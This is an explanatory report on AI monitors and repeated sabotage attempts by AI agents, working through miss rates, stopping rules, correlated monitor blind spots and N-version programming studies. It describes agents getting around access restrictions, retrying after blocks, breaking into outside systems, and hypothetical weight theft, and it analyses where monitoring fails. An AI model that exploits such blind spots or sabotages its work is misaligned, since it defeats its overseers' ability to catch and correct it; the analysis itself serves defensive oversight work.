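# Repeated sabotage attempts by AI agents and the monitors meant to catch them

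## What counts as an attempt, a monitor and an audit

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions such as browsing the web, running code, editing files and sending messages. The companies that build agents also use them for much of their own work, and they check what the agents do because nobody can yet guarantee how an agent will behave. Other AI models, called monitors, do most of this checking. They read what the agent did and flag anything that looks suspicious. Monitors make mistakes, so if an agent kept attempting something forbidden across many tasks, they would miss some of the attempts. How many they miss depends on the monitor's error rate, the number of attempts, how much time people have for closer checks, and what the operator does after the first catch. Arms inspectors and transport companies have dealt with versions of this problem for decades,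 and part of the mathematics comes from them.

Scaffolding is the code that turns a model into an agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it connects the model to tools such as a memory and a web browser, so that the model can plan and work towards a goal with much less human help. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still decides whether to act on it, whereas an agent takes the action itself. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* starts from this difference, because an agent's failure can directly lose money or break a process.

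An episode is one task or session that an agent carries out from start to finish, such as fixing a bug or spending a weekend on a research problem. An office worker who finishes four tasks a day completes about a thousand in a working year. A model can run as thousands of copies at once, day and night, and complete a thousand tasks in an hour or less. Kahn (2026) makes this comparison in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents*, noting that a rogue employee could never match an agent's speed or scale.

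The risk of sabotage depends on how similar the workers are, as well as on how many tasks they do. A firm with a thousand employees also completes a million tasks a year, but employees differ from one another, and a single dishonest one has only a thousand chances to do harm. Copies of a model share the same learned parameters, so a tendency to cheat in certain circumstances is present in all of them, and any of the million tasks could trigger it.

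### Planning for an agent that may be misaligned

Security planners call an agent untrusted when they prepare for the possibility that it is misaligned, whether or not they believe it is. A misaligned agent tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend.

Google DeepMind published a plan of this kind in June 2026. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, compare it to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but keeps a foot near the brake. The plan assumes misalignment "for security-planning purposes", as Axios puts it in *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), so the assumption is not a claim about any particular model. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, list sabotage and deception that researchers have drawn out of models in controlled settings. They add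 that these results do not necessarily mean the models will act this way once deployed, but they think the capability alone is reason enough to prepare.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far AI agents can be compared to human insiders. Pistillo and colleagues call the risks from the two "functionally indistinguishable". Rohin Shah, who leads alignment work at Google DeepMind, also borrows heavily from insider-threat practice, but told Kahn that AI is "systematically different from humans". The first view seems right about the kinds of damage an insider can do, but it is misleading for counting opportunities for sabotage, since no human insider works on a million tasks.

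AI agents also differ from employees in how their access can be limited. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) anticipated that AI systems would do more specialised work than employees, so an operator could give each one narrower permissions. But a year later Four Flynn, the company's head of security, told Kahn that a single agent may do the work of many roles, and that permissions tied to roles can then break down. When an agent's access is harder to narrow, operators have to rely more on monitoring what it does.

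### Attempts, misses and false alarms

An attempt is an episode in which the agent tries to do something that its operators have forbidden and would want to stop. "Tries" describes a computational process and doesn't imply human-like intentions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses "pursue" and "choose" in the same way. Each episode counts as at most one attempt, even if the agent tests the same access restriction forty times in one session. This is a crude way to count very long sessions, but it matches what a monitor usually judges, which is a whole record.

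An action can count as an attempt whatever the agent's motive. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events that Google DeepMind's monitors flagged had no adversarial intent behind them; often the agent had misread an instruction or was overeager to reach the user's goal. An agent that gets around an access restriction to finish its job has still made an attempt. Deleting the wrong folder because two folders have similar names is an error, even if the damage is the same. Many cases fall between these two, so the attempt rate q, the share of episodes that contain an attempt, depends on how the operator classifies them.

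Ticket checks on a railway illustrate the other terms. On a line with automatic gates at every station and a few inspectors on the trains, the gates are the monitor, because they check every passenger's ticket quickly and automatically. The miss rate, β, is the probability that a gate lets a passenger through, given that the ticket is forged. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that a gate refuses a passenger, given that the ticket is good. An inspector who walks through one carriage and studies each ticket is doing an audit, a slower and more careful review of a chosen sample.

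If the miss rate β is 2%, two in every hundred forged tickets get through. The share of people on the platform who are cheating is a different number, and it depends mostly on how many people try.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the same two Greek letters and takes ticket control in Munich as its first example. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked. A miss rate measured on ordinary passengers can therefore be too low for habitual fare dodgers, the people the inspectors most need to catch.

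A monitor can also miss attempts because it never reads them. Shah and Flynn therefore track coverage, the fraction of agent traffic that a monitor reads, separately from recall, the fraction of misaligned behaviours it catches. Recall is 1 − β, where β is the fraction it misses. If a monitor covers 99% of episodes and misses 2% of the attempts it reads, about 3% of all attempts go unflagged. This assumes that attempts are no more common in the uncovered episodes, which may be optimistic.

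*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists monitors for AI agents ranging from simple filters and event logs to detectors of unusual behaviour. Some read the agent's actions, some its written reasoning, and some the signals inside the model. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), written after several incidents with rogue agents in 2026, describes AI monitors as the main oversight that agents inside AI companies now get.

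Developers often stack monitors. The first uses little compute and reads everything, and later ones use more compute to examine what it passes on. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers followed by a human response. It lists audits of current traffic separately, among the methods for evaluating the system. For stacked monitors, the relevant β is that of the whole stack, so an attempt that the first layer flags and the second dismisses counts as a miss.

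### A million episodes

Take an operator whose agents complete one million episodes a year. One hundred of them contain an attempt, so q is 0.01%. A monitor reads every episode, with a miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. All of these numbers are fictional and serve only as illustration. On average, a year then looks like this:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
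| Episodes with an attempt | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Episodes without an attempt | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 998,902 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor classifies almost every episode correctly, but only about one in eleven of the episodes it flags contains an attempt. The two attempts it missed are among 998,902 unflagged records, which nobody has a particular reason to open.

The scale is realistic. Google DeepMind's prototype monitor has analysed a million coding tasks, according to Shah and Flynn.

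The two error rates make the monitor look better than it is. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ran several AI models over agent records that people had already labelled. (They call these models auditors, but they are monitors as this report uses the terms.) With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and around 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its true abilities. Applied to the numbers in the table, the second result gives the operator 20 misses and about 50,000 false alarms. Hall and Thompson also found that catching more cases brings more false alarms, so an operator cannot choose α and β independently.

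### Three kinds of harm

Two misses a year may be a disaster or a rounding error. It depends on how many successes the harm takes.

Some harms require only one successful attempt. Once an agent has copied a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, to an outside computer, a second copy adds little damage. For such harms, the operator needs to know the probability that at least one attempt in a year gets through. An average of two misses a year doesn't give that probability, because it could come from two misses every year or from two hundred misses in one year and none in the other ninety-nine.

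Other harms need several successful attempts. Suppose a change to a payment system takes effect only after agents approve it in three separate review sessions, so one corrupted review is not enough. The operator wants to know the probability that the monitor misses all three corrupted reviews of the same change, and the probability that it catches one early enough to withdraw the agent in time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that steps that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI saw this within single long sessions, but a monitor that judges each session alone could face the same difficulty across sessions.

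The third kind of harm grows a little with every successful attempt. Each time an agent quietly spoils an experiment, for example, the laboratory loses some days of work. The average is enough to assess this kind of harm, because expected harm is the number of attempts times the miss rate β times the harm per miss. If each spoiled experiment costs $5,000, the expected loss in the example is 100 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $10,000 a year.

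Lists of threats are not organized this way. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind's plan has three categories: direct harm, such as stealing weights; loss of control, such as a hidden copy of the model running unmonitored; and sabotage of work. The first two look mostly like harms of a single success. Sabotage could be any of the three kinds described above, since one hidden flaw in a decisive safety test might do more harm than a hundred spoiled experiments. For each threat, an operator has to ask how many successes it takes to cause harm and whether anyone can undo them. Partnership on AI makes reversibility one of its tests for how much real-time checking an agent needs. It lists payments and deleted records among its examples of what cannot be reversed, though a backup can make an otherwise catastrophic deletion quick to repair.

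### Blocking an action and finding it later

Some monitors hold an action until they have checked it, while others review the record after the action has run. Audits are nearly always of the second kind.

Shah and Flynn accept a delayed review followed by a quick repair for low-risk actions that people can reverse. They want particularly dangerous actions, such as a major cyberattack, blocked before execution, because a single success can do all the damage. A review the next morning may miss very few of these attempts, but it comes too late to prevent that damage, though it does let the operator act before the agent tries anything else.

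Much of the monitoring in practice has been delayed. Google DeepMind's prototype works on a delay, and OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents reads sessions after they end, as Tarre reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). For its long-running model, OpenAI later added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. At the example's false-alarm rate, a blocking monitor would stop legitimate work about a thousand times a year. It also has to judge an episode before seeing all of it, so the same model may well have a higher miss rate when blocking than when reviewing finished episodes.

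Delay matters most when harm builds up. Avenhaus analyses a nuclear or chemical site where the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time between the violation and its discovery. The same reasoning applies to an agent that makes repeated attempts. If it makes a hundred attempts spread evenly over a year, it makes one every three or four days. If review runs a week behind, the agent can make about two more attempts before anyone reads about the first.

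## How the chance of a miss adds up over many attempts

Suppose a monitor judges each attempt before the action runs and blocks the ones it catches. It misses 2% of attempts, and each miss is independent of the others. Over a hundred attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as 87% or as low as 2%, depending only on what the operator does after a catch.

### If a catch has no consequences

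The most lenient operator blocks the attempt and lets the agent carry on working. The monitor catches any one attempt with probability 1 − β. Because misses are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the monitor catches all n attempts with probability (1 − β)^n. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − β)^n

With 100 attempts a year and a miss rate of 2%, the chance of at least one miss in a year is about 87%, since 0.98^100 is about 0.13. The chance passes one half at the 35th attempt. The average is two misses a year, but about 13% of years have none, 27% have one, 27% have two and 32% have three or more.

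The figure of 100 attempts is an average for an operator that runs a million episodes a year with an attempt rate q of 0.01%. If chance also decides which episodes contain an attempt, each episode has a probability qβ, or two in a million, of containing one that the monitor misses. The chance of at least one miss over a million episodes is then 86.5%, almost the same as for exactly 100 attempts. This chance depends on the product of the number of episodes, the attempt rate and the miss rate, so halving how often the agent tries reduces it as much as halving how often the monitor misses.

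Neither halving lowers the risk very much. A monitor with a 1% miss rate still leaves a 63% chance that at least one of 100 sabotage attempts succeeds. To bring that chance down to 1%, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.01%, roughly 1/200 of the rate in the example.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the same calculation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to estimate the chance that a model produces an unwanted output at least once over a huge number of queries. Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a deployed model may process billions a day, so an output too rare to show up in a test can still occur once the model is deployed. If each query i has its own probability p_i of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one over n queries is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). They find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries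 with the highest probabilities.

Monitors can also be uneven, catching some attempts more reliably than others. Suppose a monitor is certain to catch 98 of 100 attempts and certain to miss the other two. Its average miss rate is 2%, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 100%, compared with the 87% that the simple formula gives. For any fixed set of attempts with a given average miss rate, unevenness can only raise this chance.

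A large number of episodes can also make a miss likely even when attempts are very rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, or records of model activity, after several of its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The search found no further cases as serious as the four already known. If one in ten million of that many episodes contained an attempt, there would be about 48 attempts, and a monitor with a 2% miss rate would have a 62% chance of missing at least one.

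The formula also applies within a single session if a control checks actions one at a time. If a block has no further consequence, the agent can try again, and each new attempt adds one to n. OpenAI found that its long-running model often kept trying after a restriction had blocked it, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model only after more than one incident.

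### If the operator withdraws the agent

If the operator withdraws the agent at the first catch, the chance of at least one success is the chance that the monitor misses the first attempt, which is β, or 2%. This holds however many attempts the agent would otherwise have made, because a catch on the first attempt prevents the rest and a miss means the agent has already succeeded.

An operator may also wait for several catches. If the stopping rule is r catches, the agent ends with nothing only when the monitor catches its first r attempts in a row. The chance of at least one success is

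1 − (1 − β)^r

which is 9.6% for r = 5. This is the earlier formula with r in place of n, because each tolerated catch gives the agent another try. An operator who tolerates a hundred catches is no safer against a first success than one who never withdraws the agent and happens to face a hundred attempts. When the operator has a stopping rule and the agent also has a limited number of attempts, the smaller of r and n goes in the exponent.

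Stopping an agent after one catch instead of five cuts the chance of successful sabotage almost fivefold, with no change to the monitor. To get the same result with the five-catch rule, an operator would need a monitor with a miss rate of 0.4% instead of 2%. An operator can change a stopping rule in an afternoon, but building a monitor that much better may take a long time or may not be possible.

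The main reason to tolerate more than one catch before withdrawing an agent is false alarms. In the example, the monitor wrongly flags one innocent episode in a thousand, while only one episode in ten thousand contains an attempt. An operator who withdrew the agent at every flag would do so about ten times before the agent had attempted anything. A workable rule therefore has to count catches that a reviewer has confirmed.

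The reviewer who confirms caught attempts can also make mistakes. Suppose that the monitor still blocks everything it flags, but the reviewer recognises only a fraction t of the caught attempts as real, and the agent keeps its access after the rest. Each attempt then succeeds with probability β, ends the agent's access with probability (1 − β)t, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that the agent succeeds before losing access is β / (β + (1 − β)t). With β = 2%, this chance rises from 2% when the reviewer recognises every caught attempt to 2.5% when the reviewer recognises 80% of them, and to 17% when the reviewer recognises 10%.

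### Harm that needs several successes

The change to a payment system, for example, goes through only after three corrupted reviews. If the first catch ends the agent's access, the agent has to get three attempts in a row past the monitor. With a miss rate of β, the chance of k successes before the first catch is β^k. For three attempts and a 2% miss rate, that is 0.000008, or one in 125,000.

Anthropic (2025) made a similar distinction in a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4. The company thought its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that require the model to act reliably and evade detection for a long time, but less about harms that a single action could cause. One reason to expect this pattern is that β^k is smaller than β, so a monitor that is mediocre against a single action can be very good against a long plan if one catch ends the plan.

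When the harm takes k successes and the operator waits for r catches, the question is whether the agent gets k attempts past the monitor before the monitor catches r. This is the problem of points, which Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat solved in the seventeenth century for two players whose game ends early. Random's *The Negative Binomial Distribution*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, derives the chance that one player wins a given number of points before the other reaches a different number. Here the agent scores a point for each miss and the monitor scores one for each catch.

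For the agent to win the race, its k-th miss has to come while the monitor has made some number j of catches that is smaller than r. Any one such sequence has probability β^k (1 − β)^j. The last attempt in the sequence must be a miss, but the j catches can fall anywhere among the k + j − 1 attempts before it, which they can do in C(k + j − 1, j) ways. (C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of m.) Adding up the cases from j = 0 to j = r − 1 gives

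P = β^k × [ C(k − 1, 0) + C(k, 1)(1 − β) + … + C(k + r − 2, r − 1)(1 − β)^(r − 1) ]

The terms in the formula come from the negative binomial distribution, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Negative binomial distribution* describes as the distribution of the number of failures before a given number of successes in a series of independent trials. Here each miss counts as a success and each catch as a failure, so the formula adds the probabilities of having exactly 0, 1, and so on up to r − 1 catches before the k-th miss.

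For k = 3, r = 5 and β = 2%, the bracket is 1 + 2.94 + 5.76 + 9.41 + 13.84, or about 32.95. Multiplying by 0.000008 gives 0.00026, or about 1 in 3,800.

The table gives the chance that the agent reaches the number of successes it needs, at a miss rate of 2%. Except in the last row, the agent can keep making attempts until the operator withdraws it.

| Stopping rule | One success needed | Two needed | Three needed |
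|---|---|---|---|
| First catch | 2% | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| Second catch | 4.0% | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| Fifth catch | 9.6% | 0.57% | 0.026% |
| Twentieth catch | 33% | 6.5% | 0.93% |
| Never, but only 100 attempts | 87% | 60% | 32% |

Leniency raises the risk by a larger factor when the harm takes more successes. Stopping the agent at the fifth catch instead of the first multiplies the risk by about 5 if one success is enough, by 14 if the agent needs two, and by 33 if it needs three. An agent that needs three successes must succeed three times in a row if it is stopped at the first catch, but if it is stopped at the fifth, it can be caught up to four times along the way, in many possible orders. An operator who relies on the difficulty of long plans therefore has to be strict about catches, since tolerance removes much of that protection.

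Without a stopping rule, the monitor gives no protection against an agent that has enough time. Random has an exercise about a missile that fails on 2% of its launches, the same rate at which the monitor here misses sabotage attempts. The fourth failure comes on average at the 200th launch, and there is a 57% chance of at least four failures in the first 200. The same figures apply to an agent that needs four successes and faces no consequences when caught. If the first catch ended its access, its chance of reaching four successes would be about one in six million.

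### Attempts that go unnoticed and still fail

So far every miss has counted as a success for the agent. But an agent may get past the monitor and still fail, because its code has a bug or a file it needs isn't there. Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds, given that the monitor misses it.

With a stop at the first catch, each attempt can now end in three ways. It works with probability sβ. The monitor catches it with probability 1 − β, and the agent loses its access. Or it goes unnoticed and fails, with probability (1 − s)β, and the agent is back where it started. If P is the chance of eventual success, then P = sβ + (1 − s)βP, and solving for P gives

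P = sβ / (sβ + 1 − β)

Unnoticed failures drop out, and P depends only on how often an attempt works compared with how often the monitor catches it.

If one unnoticed attempt in ten works and the monitor misses 2% of attempts, a single attempt has a 0.200% chance of success. An agent that keeps trying until it is first caught has a 0.204% chance. Persistence adds almost nothing here because the monitor nearly always catches the first attempt. It helps much more against a very poor monitor that misses 90% of attempts, raising the chance of success from 9% to 47%.

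P can replace β in the earlier formulas for stopping rules. For example, if the operator tolerates five catches, the chance of at least one working attempt is about 1%. If the operator never withdraws the agent, the chance is 18% over 100 attempts and approaches certainty as the attempts continue, however small s is.

Risk can be low because s is low as well as because the monitor is good. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. The researchers, from the evaluation group METR, worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards. Limited capabilities lower s, and they may also lower β, since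 clumsy attempts are easier to spot. So both numbers could rise with the next model even if the operator changed nothing.

### Why repetition can help the agent or the monitor

People in computer security have long argued about this. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, compared two rules of thumb. An intruder needs to break into only one machine to compromise an organisation, and a defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start a response. Bejtlich added that a bigger intrusion is more likely to be noticed.

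If an agent makes 100 sabotage attempts against a monitor with a 2% miss rate, the monitor has an 87% chance of missing at least one. The chance that it catches at least one of n attempts is 1 − β^n, where β is the miss rate, and this reaches 99.96% after two attempts. Over 100 attempts, then, the monitor will probably miss at least one and catch at least one. If a catch has no consequences, one miss is enough for the agent to succeed, and every further attempt helps it. If a catch ends the agent's access, the outcome depends on whether a miss or a catch comes first.

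When the operator stops the agent at the first catch, repetition helps the monitor only if the harm takes several successes, or if a later catch lets the operator undo what the agent has already done. Otherwise, when one success is enough, further attempts help neither side, because the agent's chance of success is β after the first attempt and stays there.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about threats that people can reverse and threats that they can't. In both cases the company concludes that catastrophic harm from its internal use of models is "likely to be mitigated". For most reversible threats, it argues that a model that causes harm will probably make many attempts, many of those attempts will be monitored, the monitor will probably catch at least one, and the company will then act.

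This reasoning can hold even when monitoring is quite poor. If monitors read only half of all episodes and catch 98% of the attempts they read, they miss 51% of attempts overall but have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one in ten. On average the agent succeeds about once before it is first caught, which may be acceptable if people can reverse the damage. The same monitoring would be close to useless against theft of a model's weights, because the first attempt has a 51% chance of succeeding. A high chance of eventually catching an agent is therefore not evidence of safety against irreversible harms.

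The last step, in which the company acts on the catch, has drawn criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, thezvi doubts that the dangerous kind of misalignment would stand out from the kinds the company already detects and tolerates, so t may be small. If the operator in the half-monitored example acts on only one catch in ten, the chance that ten attempts lead to any action falls from 99.9% to 39%. The objection does not establish that t is small, and a reviewer might well be able to tell an attempt to steal weights from ordinary overreach. But the argument requires a reasonably high t, and the rate at which the monitor flags attempts does not show that t is high.

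### Assumptions behind the formulas

Most of the simplifications in these formulas make the operator's position look better than it would be, though a few can make it look worse.

- Misses are independent. If the monitor has a blind spot, one miss makes another more likely, and β^k can be far too low.
- The miss rate is the same for every attempt and does not change over time. It may be lower for the attempts that matter most: when OpenAI replayed past sessions of its long-running model with new safeguards, it judged every unwanted action that they missed to be of low severity. It may also rise, if the agent learns from earlier attempts.
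- The monitor reads every episode. An operator can allow for known gaps by raising β, as in the half-monitored example, but not for gaps it doesn't know about. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and overlooked a set that contained a fourth case, from January 2026, which it found only in August.
- The monitor blocks an attempt before it does any harm, and a withdrawal takes effect at once. If twenty copies of the agent each make an attempt before the operator can react, the chance of at least one success is 33%, even with a stop at the first catch.
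- A withdrawal covers every copy of the agent, and no replacement with the same tendencies takes over. Otherwise the count of catches starts again from zero.
- Except where t appears, the operator recognises every caught attempt as real. False alarms never end the agent's access.
- The agent does not adjust to the stopping rule. An agent that knew a single catch would end its access might make one carefully chosen attempt, or none.

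## Linked misses, second monitors and resampled actions

Two monitors that both miss 2% of sabotage attempts on average can fail in very different ways. An agent can attempt different kinds of sabotage, such as copying files to an outside computer or weakening a test that its own code has to pass. Suppose a uniform monitor misses 2% of the attempts of every kind, with each miss independent of the others, while a blind-spot monitor misses every attempt of 2% of the kinds and catches all the rest. If a developer tested both on one example of each kind, both would catch about 98%.

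The difference appears when an agent makes repeated attempts. Suppose it makes 100, all of the same kind, and is equally likely to choose any kind.

| Over 100 attempts of one kind | Uniform monitor | Blind-spot monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses | 2 | 2 |
| Monitor catches none | almost 0% | 2% |
| Monitor catches all | 13% | 98% |
| At least one success, if a catch has no consequences | 87% | 2% |
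| At least one success, if the first catch ends access | 2% | 2% |
| Three successes, if the first catch ends access | 0.0008% | 2% |

The uniform monitor is almost certain to catch at least one of the 100 attempts, because its chance of missing them all is 0.02^100. The blind-spot monitor has a 2% chance of missing them all.

If a catch has no consequences and one success is enough, the blind-spot monitor is safer. In the earlier example, the monitor certain to miss two attempts out of 100 was less safe because the attempts were of different kinds. Here the attempts are all alike, so the monitor misses either all of them or none.

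An operator who relies on catching the agent eventually should worry much more about the blind-spot monitor. With the uniform monitor, a second attempt makes a catch almost certain, but with the blind-spot monitor the chance of a catch is 98% whether the agent makes one attempt or a million. Anthropic argues that, for reversible threats, monitoring will probably catch at least one of many attempts, but with the blind-spot monitor more attempts don't raise that probability. Nor does a plan that needs more successes become less likely to work, so an agent that needs three is 2,500 times as likely to get them as it would be against the uniform monitor.

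This depends on the attempts being alike. If the agent picked a new kind of attempt at random each time, the blind-spot monitor would also miss each one with an independent probability of 2%, and the two monitors would be indistinguishable. Copies of one model share the same parameters, so they seem more likely to repeat a few kinds of attempt than to keep producing new ones.

Real monitors probably catch some attempts even in their blind spots. If a monitor misses 90% of the attempts of some kind, it will almost certainly catch at least one of 100, but on average nine will succeed before the first catch.

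Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, give some evidence that AI monitors are uneven in this way. They assembled 3,010 examples of AI behaviour, half of them misbehaviour, in three groups: breaches of safety rules or permissions, answers swayed by cues in the prompt, and tricks that meet a task's literal requirements without doing the task. They tested 22 models as monitors, then trained a small one on about 154,000 further examples. The training helped mostly with misbehaviour similar to the examples and did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar strategies. A developer who trains a monitor on known attempts may thus lower its average miss rate while leaving its blind spots unchanged. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that average scores for agents in general mostly reflect frequent, easy cases and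 can hide rare, severe failures.

### Adding a second monitor

The obvious remedy is to add a second monitor that also reads every episode, and have the operator act if either monitor flags it. If the two monitors miss attempts independently, the chance that both miss the same attempt is the product of their miss rates, β₁β₂. Two such monitors that each miss 2% of attempts would both miss only 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

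In general the product needs a correction:

P(both miss) = β₁β₂ + Cov

Cov is the covariance of the two misses, which measures how much more often they coincide than they would if they were independent. It equals ρ√(β₁(1 − β₁)β₂(1 − β₂)), where ρ is the correlation between the misses. For two monitors with 2% miss rates, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.04% to 0.24%, about six times the product of the two rates. With a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 1.02%, so the second monitor cuts misses by about half, whereas it would divide them by fifty if the misses were independent. If both monitors have the same blind spot and no other weakness, the correlation is 1 and the second monitor catches nothing that the first one misses.

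The correction matters so much because the product is tiny. When misses are rare, even a little overlap swamps it.

A second monitor also adds false alarms. In the example of a million episodes, two monitors could raise up to 2,000 instead of 1,000. An operator could avoid this by acting only when both flag an episode, but an attempt would then escape whenever either one missed it, and the combined miss rate could be as high as 4%. Stacked monitors have the same drawback, since the later layers can reduce false alarms but not misses.

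### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s with programs instead of monitors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions at once, and a vote decides the output. Its advocates assumed that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then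 ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson list. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

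About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Some came from gaps in mathematical understanding. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of these cases. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

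Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, so they concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. Some of its proponents still objected strongly, and the two researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused these critics of misdescribing the work.

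Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used the original specification and varied the agent software, the model and the programming language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most of the failing programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

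Redundancy still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups averaged 131 failures. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made and left the ones that programs shared. A second monitor would probably do much the same, so it might still be worth having.

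### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if nobody copied anything. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

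E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from one input to another. The square of the average is the product rule. The variance is the extra risk, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Their illustration uses two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin affects the other, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25% because they share a condition.

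The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. On average, a program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs then fail together about 145 times as often as the product rule predicts. An engineer who assumed independence would use five versions to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but would need seventeen.

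The same equation describes the uniform and the blind-spot monitor if θ(x) is the chance that the monitor misses an attempt of kind x. The variance is zero for the uniform monitor, so it misses both of two attempts of the same kind 0.04% of the time. The variance is 0.0196 for the blind-spot monitor, so it misses both 2% of the time. Repeating an attempt against one monitor is therefore mathematically the same problem as showing one attempt to two similar monitors.

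Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population of programmers. An operator can try to do better by building two monitors in different ways, perhaps one that reads the agent's actions and one that reads signals inside the model. The covariance of the two sets of miss rates then replaces the variance in the equation. This covariance can be close to zero, or even negative if the attempts that are hard for one monitor to catch are easy for the other.

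Keeping two monitors different takes some effort. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that improve through debugging, and examines how debugging can make the versions more reliable but also more alike. Something similar could happen to two monitors if a developer trains both on the same caught attempts.

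### How often language models make the same errors

Most of the evidence on AI models comes from exam questions, graded answers and code. Records of sabotage are scarcer, so the measurements below are better evidence that models' errors overlap than of how much monitors' misses do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time. Guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. An operator who chooses two highly accurate monitors may therefore find that they miss the same sabotage.

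Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models as judges that decide which of two answers is better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Google models judging the same questions. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

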